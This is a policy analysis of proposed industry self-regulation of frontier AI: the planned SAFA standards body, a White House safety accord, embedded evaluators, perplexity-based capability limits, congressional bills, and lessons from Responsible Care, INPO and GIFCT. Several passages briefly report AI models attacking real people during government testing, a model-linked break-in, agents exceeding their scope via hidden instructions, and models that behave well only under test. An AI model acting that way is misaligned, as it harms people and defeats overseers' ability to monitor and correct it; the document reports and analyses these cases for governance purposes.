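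The lack of a government supervisor was therefore a fallback, but it still makes a large difference. Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded regulator that answered to the government. Under the reported plan, the industry would fund the body without government supervision.

李 writes that the working group was considering several people for the leadership, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed White House science policy under President Biden. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The group had not yet contacted some of the others on the list.

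Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject very well, but their other roles could create conflicts of interest. METR tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes might help write the qualifications her own organisation would need.

As of early December 2026, the companies planning SAFA have not announced its launch, named its leaders or published its rules. Most of what is known about its design comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information in September, and the companies may have changed the plan since.

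### SAFA's reported design

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and the reported plan for SAFA.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Testing | Examines firms' records and conduct | Tests models before release | Supports testing by third parties, and may test models itself |
| Incidents | Members must report certain complaints and violations | Developers help to fix critical flaws found after release | Sets rules for reporting safety and security incidents |
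| Outside auditors | Relies mainly on its own examiners | Encourages a range of third-party auditors | Sets qualifications for auditors |
| Who takes part | Every broker that deals with the public | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |

The biggest open question about testing is whether SAFA would do any itself. CAISI already tests models for the government, but some members of the working group doubt it has enough resources and want SAFA to add tests. The companies have not settled how the two would divide the work.

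CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had removed its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. A private body would be less exposed to disputes inside the government, but CAISI can work with classified information much more easily. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that an organisation with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

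SAFA's incident rules could fill a gap, since the Forum has chosen to take no part in mandatory reporting. Common definitions would make incidents comparable across companies. But the reports do not make clear who would receive the notices. If they went only to SAFA, the government might learn of a serious accident after the company's competitors. Developers would still have to meet California's deadlines.

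The qualifications for auditors may be the most useful part of the plan. At present anyone can call themselves an AI safety auditor. SAFA could require auditors to have relevant skills, secure facilities and no financial interest in the developer. SAFA would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices that auditors could check. For example, a promise to red-team models could become a rule that specifies the kinds of attack, the number of attempts and the evidence a company must keep.

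SAFA would decide which models count as frontier models. 李 reports that SAFA's planners do not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, but could include them later if their models reach the threshold. Whoever sets the threshold can burden a rival by including it, or deny it the prestige of official recognition by leaving it out. A formula published in advance would reduce this problem, as would a board that the three founders did not control.

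The standards would be voluntary, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and no report describes a penalty for breaking them. Fines would have to be very large to deter companies. For example, if a month's delay for safety testing cost a developer $500 million in sales, and SAFA caught half of the companies that skipped the tests, a fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make skipping them cost more, on average, than the delay. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Expulsion would deter companies only if customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with developers outside SAFA.

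The Forum and SAFA would overlap on best practices and standards. A practical reason for a separate body may be that Meta, whose chief executive opposed the idea, has a seat on the Forum's board. Three companies can also agree on binding rules more easily than six. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution. The Forum's history partly supports this view, because its founders set it up days after promising the White House they would join such a body.

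### The White House accord

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate safety accord with the White House. It contained four commitments but no dates. The companies then agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the deadlines on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

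| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which will check compliance |

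These steps are voluntary, and the last is only an aim. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so two companies could both meet the January deadline with very different rules. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also choose auditors before SAFA has published any qualifications for them, so the first audits may not be comparable.

The accord's membership differs from the Forum's in a revealing way.

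| Company | Member of the Forum | Signed the accord | Planning SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | No | Yes | No |

Meta and Nvidia signed the accord although their chief executives opposed a new regulator. They probably signed because it leaves each company in charge of its own safety rules and has no common tests that a competitor could help write. The wider membership has some value, since Nvidia and SpaceX, which don't belong to the Forum, have promised to bring in outsiders. But Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop models and run large cloud services, have not made the same promise.

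### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An evaluator tests what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether a company has done what it promised, for example by asking for proof that staff ran the required tests and acted on the results. A company needs both, because even an excellent evaluation is of little use if managers ignore it.

Some evaluators already work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

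OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An evaluator embedded in a company can see things that a visitor would miss. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, but an evaluator inside OpenAI could have asked why nobody was monitoring the model.

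METR's access is less secure than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. A bank cannot remove its examiners, because they work for the government, whereas METR depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing. The Council on Foreign Relations identifies this as a general weakness of current testing, in which developers grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. SAFA could help by making continued access a condition of membership.

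### A proposed limit on capability

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control of AI. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

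To enforce such a limit, companies need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p(wᵢ) is the probability a model gave to the word that actually came next at each point in a passage, its perplexity over N words is

exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ)].

If a model gives the four words of a passage probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, its perplexity is about 2.8, meaning it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Developers could therefore agree on a passage and a minimum perplexity, and stop when a model's perplexity fell below that minimum.

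This measurement has some advantages over ordinary benchmarks. Models do not reach the maximum score as easily, and it requires few resources. A developer can also make it during training, before the model has learned to use tools or carry out tasks.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, a model can learn to break into computer networks without becoming much better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan also thought that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning because they could keep making their models more capable while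 staying within the agreed score.

Training compute is not an obvious replacement. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. A limit at that level would have missed some of the year's most capable models.

His objections are convincing if perplexity is the only measure, but weaker if several measures are combined, such as perplexity and direct tests of hacking, biological knowledge and the ability to automate AI research. The companies would then need an outsider to run the tests on unreleased models, since none could safely rely on a rival's own figures. Embedded evaluators might be able to do this if every participating company admitted them.

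An agreement among competitors to hold back their products would also face a serious antitrust problem. Government supervision can reduce it. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court allowed the exchange's members to fix their commissions because the SEC had authority over them. SAFA would have no such supervisor. It could probably publish a capability test without much legal risk, but telling its members when to stop would be much riskier.

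### Arguments for and against self-regulation

Supporters of SAFA can argue that an industry body would act faster than Congress and could pay enough to attract people who understand frontier models. It could also replace an obsolete test without waiting for a new law. These advantages matter in a field where a benchmark may become useless within a year. However, the Forum moved slowly towards its information-sharing agreement, which gives some reason to doubt that an industry body would be fast.

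Common rules would also help the three planners to be careful, since parts of their safety frameworks now depend on what their rivals do. If each could see an independent audit of the others, it would have less reason to relax its own safeguards. SAFA could do this even without fines, as long as the audits were honest and the main competitors took part.

The most common objection is that the companies would control their own regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing customers. An AI evaluator that depends on a few large developers has a similar reason to avoid upsetting them.

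The council proposes that funds from outside the industry pay for writing the standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. This seems better than relying on an independent board alone, because board members have less freedom if the companies they are judging fund the organisation. It would also be harder to finance. Hassabis wants industry money because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing.

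Smaller developers have another concern. Aidan Gomez, who leads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with SAFA's three planners, so both sides have an interest in the dispute.

The danger is greatest for developers that let people download their models. A standard might require companies to monitor accounts and block suspicious users. That is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers, but nobody can do it for a model that runs on a stranger's computer. Such a rule would in effect prohibit open release of frontier models. The founders might believe this is necessary because open models are the hardest to make safe after release. But they would gain commercially from the rule, so they should have to justify it to people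 who would not.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now heads the non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but asked for a clear plan to make them compulsory and for independent audits of whether companies comply. Hassabis's proposal had at least an outline of such a plan. SAFA has lost the most obvious route to compulsory rules, because only a government can bar a company that fails the tests from the market. Nick Clegg, who welcomed Meta's entry to the Forum in 2024, has since left the company and joined the critics of self-policing, according to Stan.

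Compulsory American rules would apply to foreign developers that want American customers, and other countries might copy the standards, much as many drug regulators rely on the US Food and Drug Administration. But Kahn notes that the rules would not cover a model that a government builds for its own military. Allies may also hesitate to accept standards from a body that American companies fund.

### The bills before Congress

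Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
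| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Requirement before release | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need the government's approval | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. It covers a model's use inside the company as well as its release, so it could apply to cases like the Hugging Face break-in. It would also make developers liable for certain unintended harms their models cause to other people. CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research. This is close to what Altman and Brockman proposed, except that a company could not leave the agreement when a competitor moved ahead.

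SAFA could still be useful under the other two bills. Both rely on independent organisations to test models, and someone would have to decide which organisations are competent. If SAFA had already written good qualifications for auditors, the new regulator could adopt them. But if those qualifications favoured the companies' existing partners, the law might make that advantage permanent.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic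 faced in June, but it would be hard to prove that a danger nobody has seen before is imminent.

None of these bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will have more power, but Trump could veto them. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of its sponsors is a Republican.

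The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

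## Why the remit changed, and what earlier industry bodies achieved

The Forum's early work covered frameworks and testing. Between 2023 and 2026 it added information sharing, jailbreak ratings and work on distillation. Counting its publications gives a rough measure of this change, and their timing helps test explanations for it.

### What the Forum published each year

The table sorts 25 publications by main subject. It covers the issue briefs, technical reports and research update that the Frontier Model Forum listed as of September 2026, plus the jailbreak rating framework that followed in November. It leaves out news, testimony and comments to government bodies.

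| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Testing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Biology | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Cyber and security | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Information sharing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 25 |

Security became the Forum's largest subject in 2026. The Forum had published two briefs on security in 2024, then nothing more on it for almost fifteen months. Work on frameworks and biology peaked in between, and work on testing continued throughout.

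These numbers are small, and some publications could go in more than one row. The February 2026 report on cyber risks belongs to both the frameworks and the cyber workstreams, and the Frontier Model Forum describes it as the first in its series on a specific risk. The Forum's annual report also lists several testing publications under frameworks. With those publications counted there, frameworks would account for three publications in 2024, five in 2025 and one in 2026, so the decline in general work on frameworks appears under either sorting.

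The count also excludes private work, including everything the members exchange under their 2025 agreement. It may especially understate cyber work, because the Frontier Model Forum has experts review all cyber material for security hazards before publication. A breakdown of spending by workstream would be a better measure, but the Forum's annual report divides spending only into programmes, administration and development.

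### Four explanations and what they predict

Each of the four main explanations for the change predicts something different about its timing or content.

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
|---|---|
| The founders' plan, carried out in stages | Later work has a basis in the 2023 documents and starts before outside events demand it |
| Rising attacks and model abilities | Work on a subject grows as models become more dangerous in that field |
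| Governments' turn from "safety" to "security" | Changes follow the official renamings of 2025 |
| Members' commercial interest | The Forum works on problems that cost its members money and avoids rules that would do so |

The information-sharing agreement is the best evidence that the remit changed as the founders had planned. They promised such an exchange in 2023, and the agreement took about a year to negotiate, so the work must have begun around early 2024. That was before DeepSeek released R1 and before the British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum had done its work "in anticipation of the AI capabilities we see today", and the dates support him, at least for the agreement.

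But the founders' aims were so broad that almost any project on severe risks would fit them. Those aims do not explain why the Forum chose to work on distillation in early 2026, or why it has published no brief or report on chemical weapons alone, although its mission statement mentions them.

The growth of model abilities explains the choice of subjects better. Three of the five biology publications appeared between March and July 2025, around the time that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that their models might be approaching or crossing biological thresholds. In cybersecurity, Meserole's testimony describes steady progress:

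- In summer 2024 an AI agent found and repaired a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, during a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.
- In spring 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used general-purpose models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.
- By August 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 more.
- That autumn an attacker deployed malware that called on general-purpose models to write parts of its code as it ran.

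The Forum published its report on cyber risks in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. This timing is consistent with the Forum following the trend rather than simply reacting to one alarming model.

However, if the trend was visible for nearly two years, as Meserole says, it is odd that the Forum published nothing on cyber risks in 2025. It may have worked on them privately. With $3 million in annual revenue, it may also have had too few staff to cover biology, frameworks and cyber risks at once. If it took up these subjects one at a time for that reason, it could seem to have changed direction even if its aims stayed the same.

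### The 2025 renamings

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The Frontier Model Forum changed its wording around the same time. Its stated mission mentioned only safety in August 2024, but by December 2025 it had added "security". Its website listed a workstream as "Safety Frameworks" in 2025 and as "Frontier Frameworks" in 2026, when the site also had a new workstream on nuclear risks. The annual report also drops "safety" from the titles of two earlier briefs on frameworks.

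The AI Safety Fund is a more telling example. In the annual report, Meserole wrote that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and methods, "including novel safety evaluations". Six months later he gave a homeland security subcommittee the same figure, but for "AI security research and evaluations". Both descriptions are defensible, since the fund's projects cover topics ranging from cyberattacks to deceptive behaviour by AI systems. His choice of words seems to have depended partly on the audience.

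There is less evidence that governments changed the work itself. The Forum published its first security brief seven months before the British renaming. The British institute had also been working on cyber risks under its old name. In November 2024 it published *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), which set out how a developer could argue that a model's offensive cyber abilities posed an acceptable risk. Work labelled "safety" therefore already covered much of what people later called "security".

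Titles can mislead because they sometimes repeat someone else's wording. In response to requests from the US government, the Forum commented on "safety considerations" for chemical and biological models in December 2024 and on "security considerations" for AI agents in March 2026, using the government's phrase each time. The renamings probably affected how the Forum presented itself more than what it studied, although officials' priorities may have encouraged the growth of cyber work in 2026.

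### Commercial interest

Commercial interest best explains the work on distillation, because distillation directly threatens the members' revenue. Commercial interest may also have contributed to the jailbreak rating framework. A reported jailbreak had kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks, and a scale like the one Anthropic then proposed could help a company show officials that a particular jailbreak is minor.

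The scale could also help people who report jailbreaks, because it would give them and developers a common basis for arguing about a flaw's severity. The AI Frontiers article on disclosure, co-written by FAR.AI's leader, Adam Gleave, describes developers who listen to researchers but dispute how serious a flaw is, decide alone when to repair it, and do not guarantee that they will act.

Most of the Forum's work is harder to explain by commercial interest. Companies gain little revenue from better tests of biological weapons risk, and stricter safeguards can annoy scientists who pay to use their models. Only two of the 25 publications, one on distillation and one on jailbreak ratings, closely match a recent commercial dispute.

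The members' interests may explain more about what the Forum has not done. It has set no standard that a model must meet before release, announced no inspections and published no penalties for members. A company worried about costs would oppose all three measures. But the Forum's small budget and competition law would also discourage them, so their absence does not prove a commercial motive.

The Forum's remit changed for several reasons. The founders' plan explains the information-sharing agreement, and model abilities explain much of the order in which the Forum took up its subjects. Governments influenced the terms it used, and commercial interest seems to have helped put distillation on the agenda.

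### Does loss of control get less attention?

The Frontier Model Forum's mission statement mentions weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyber threats, but not models that act outside human control. The Forum also has no workstream on loss of control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) treats advanced autonomous behaviour as one of three main areas of risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. This includes systems that could improve themselves or carry out AI research alone. The information-sharing agreement also covers model autonomy. In January 2026 the Forum published a brief on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help them notice that it is planning something harmful. The AI Safety Fund has also paid for research on deception and scheming.

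Still, that brief on monitoring is the only one of the 25 publications mainly about overseeing a model's own behaviour, compared with 11 on biology, cyber risks and security. Legislators have given the subject more prominence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, list recent measures that address loss of control, including California's SB 53, the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI and a US Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

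The need for this work became clearer in 2026. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the British AI Security Institute, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that take consequential actions outside their intended scope, for reasons including hidden instructions from attackers and errors that build up over many steps. In his testimony, Meserole recommended that for riskier uses no single agent should be able to read private data, take in untrusted content and also communicate with the outside world. That restriction limits the damage whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent has gone wrong by itself, so it is useful to treat such behaviour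 as a security problem. But the restriction does not show developers how to recognise a model that behaves well only during tests.

Competitors can also work together more easily on misuse by outsiders. Every member benefits from stopping a common attacker, but evidence that a model escaped control embarrasses the company that built it. The imbalance may partly reflect what members are comfortable discussing as a group.

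### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

Other industries have tried self-regulation for longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe. The chemical industry was one of them. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

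The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in October 1989. All its members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Under the codes, companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each decided by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for this.

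In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used reports that American factories had to send to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 participating companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, mostly large ones, and they owned about a third of the facilities.

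A simple total of emissions would have treated every chemical as equally harmful. King and Lenox therefore calculated each facility's emissions as

E = Σ w(c) × e(c),

where e(c) is the number of pounds of a chemical released and w(c) is a weight for its toxicity. They based the weights on the size of an accidental spill that required emergency action. For arsenic this was one pound, and for isopropyl alcohol it was 5,000 pounds, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

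They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and product type would normally emit, and counted those that emitted more as relatively dirty. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for differences such as company size and how well known the company was, which they measured by asking business students which names and brands they recognised.

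Companies that were dirtier than others in their part of the industry were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace.

The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that the programme failed to speed up their improvement. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, membership had no significant effect in either direction. That method could detect an effect only in the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study measured routine pollution, so it could not show whether the programme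 prevented accidents.

King and Lenox think that membership in Responsible Care protected weak companies from criticism. Outsiders could not easily tell who was following the codes, so a poor performer could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change little. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective action problems in the programme. Basta reports in the trade press that Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and auditing, so the results up to 1996 are for a weaker version of the programme.

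As in that version, companies with safety frameworks choose many of their own targets, and the Forum has announced no inspections of how they meet them. The Forum, however, has six members instead of 160, so members can more easily notice when one of them breaks its promises. But outsiders have less data than King and Lenox had. No public register records how often each company's models help with a dangerous request, and a catastrophe may be so rare that years without one are weak evidence of safety.

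### INPO and nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has a much better reputation. American utilities created it after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A panel set up by President Carter had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. It collects operating data from its members year-round, sends teams to inspect their plants, and shares what it learns so that plants can avoid each other's mistakes. In an interview in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Ho Nieh, chair of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

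INPO membership is voluntary, but utilities have good reasons to cooperate. Insurers consult INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. The regulator, the NRC, can also act on what INPO finds. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

Safety also saves the utilities money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In 1998, researchers at MIT modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

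It is harder to show that INPO prevented accidents. King and Lenox could compare member chemical companies with non-members, but researchers can't do this for INPO because every nuclear utility joined. Government rules and reactor operators' experience also changed after 1979. Shutdowns are more common than accidents and easier to measure, but a plant can run reliably and still be unprepared for a rare emergency.

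The comparison with AI has several weaknesses. King and Lenox, drawing on the political scientist Joseph Rees, note that regulation limited economic competition between utilities. A utility could therefore admit a problem without expecting to lose customers to another, whereas AI developers compete for the same users. Utilities also lose money when an unsafe plant shuts down, but an AI developer can often earn money sooner by shortening its tests.

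INPO relies on shared habits, so it now has to persuade each new reactor company that those habits are worth adopting. AI bodies may face the same problem. Of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026, though some others said they might join later. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. INPO may still recruit most of the newcomers, as it had 11 reactor suppliers in its programme and was in contact with a dozen more companies.

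Government support can weaken as well. Nieh has justified a plan for fewer NRC inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the regulator does less because INPO works well, INPO may lose some of the outside pressure that helped it succeed. Legislators could make the same mistake by treating the existence of an AI standards body as a reason to postpone government oversight.

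### GIFCT and shared databases

The work of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is closer to the Forum's information sharing. Technology companies created GIFCT in 2017, under pressure from American and European governments after attacks in Paris and Brussels. It helps companies find copies of terrorist images and videos on their services.

When a company identifies such a video, software turns it into a hash, a number that works as a digital fingerprint. The company adds the hash to a shared database, with labels for the type of content and any terrorist group involved. Other companies compare the hashes with material on their own services and can find visually similar copies without receiving the original video or any user's data. GIFCT members decide for themselves what to do with a match, and they can object to a label they think is wrong.

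By July 2021 the database contained hashes for 320,000 distinct items, according to ASIS International's *Tech Counterterrorism Organization Expands Focus to Include Ethnonationalists, Domestic Extremists*. GIFCT had also responded to more than 150 violent incidents since April 2019 to check whether they had an online side. These figures show that members used the system, but they don't measure how much terrorist material it kept offline or how many lawful posts the companies removed by mistake. The Forum has published less than this about its own exchanges.

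At first, the database mainly covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list and a few live-streamed attacks (Culliford, 2021). In 2021 GIFCT added attackers' manifestos, publications with terrorist groups' branding, and links to specific terrorist content (Digital Watch, *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism expands its database*).

Civil society groups had already criticised the database's expanding use and scope in a July 2020 letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2020). They also warned that government involvement could lead to censorship outside the law. WITNESS (2020), a human rights organisation that signed the letter, pointed out that people had no remedy when companies wrongly removed their posts. It also complained that terms such as "terrorism" and "extremism" were unclear.

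GIFCT had a reasonable case for widening its scope. Its review of the database reported that many of the people it consulted thought the existing scope was too narrow and reflected bias, because it concentrated on Islamist material and neglected white supremacist material (GIFCT, 2021). The expansion partly answered this complaint, but it made mistakes more likely to affect lawful speech. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the expansion increased the need for transparency and accountability.

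The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* describes a move from sharing hashes, which identify pieces of content, to sharing "signals", which can include usernames and web links. This may be riskier because a username identifies a person or an organisation, so a mistake can cause someone to lose their account.

Members of the Forum face a similar choice between sharing a jailbreak, which is a technique, and sharing evidence that a particular customer is a distiller. Sharing evidence about a customer needs stronger protection against mistakes. The analogy is weaker technically, because a copied video still looks like the original, whereas an attacker can reword a jailbreak completely. AI companies therefore need to understand why an attack works and cannot rely on matching fingerprints.

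### Conditions for success

The table compares the three older bodies with the Forum.

| | Responsible Care until 1996 | INPO | GIFCT's database | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Site visits and continuous monitoring | None; members decide how to use matches | None announced |
| Consequences for a weak member | Expulsion, never used for poor performance | Exposure to the regulator and insurers | None for ignoring a match | None published |
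| Regulator behind the body | None enforcing the codes | NRC | None enforcing use of the database | None |
| Evidence of results | Members improved no faster than others | Fewer unexpected shutdowns | Figures on use, but not on effects | General statements by the Forum |

The most successful of the three older bodies had inspections, real consequences and the backing of a regulator. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to administer penalties. The outsiders have to be independent, so that a company cannot use penalties against a rival, and they need enough access to see what members are doing. King and Lenox suggest that independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups could do part of this work if a government does not.

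Three cases cannot show which condition matters most. INPO had all the conditions, along with limited competition and a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Some kinds of cooperation can also be useful without penalties. A company that receives a new hash or jailbreak can often use it at once for its own benefit, whereas it may need outside pressure to delay a profitable release. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a University of Oxford paper that draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power, also describes an important role for voluntary work that uses AI companies' expertise and resources.

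Frontier AI has weaker versions of the conditions that helped INPO. Anthropic and OpenAI have evaluators inside them, and California can fine companies that break their own safety frameworks. When officials considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Bill Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission, said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. The three companies planning SAFA would start without strong federal regulation.
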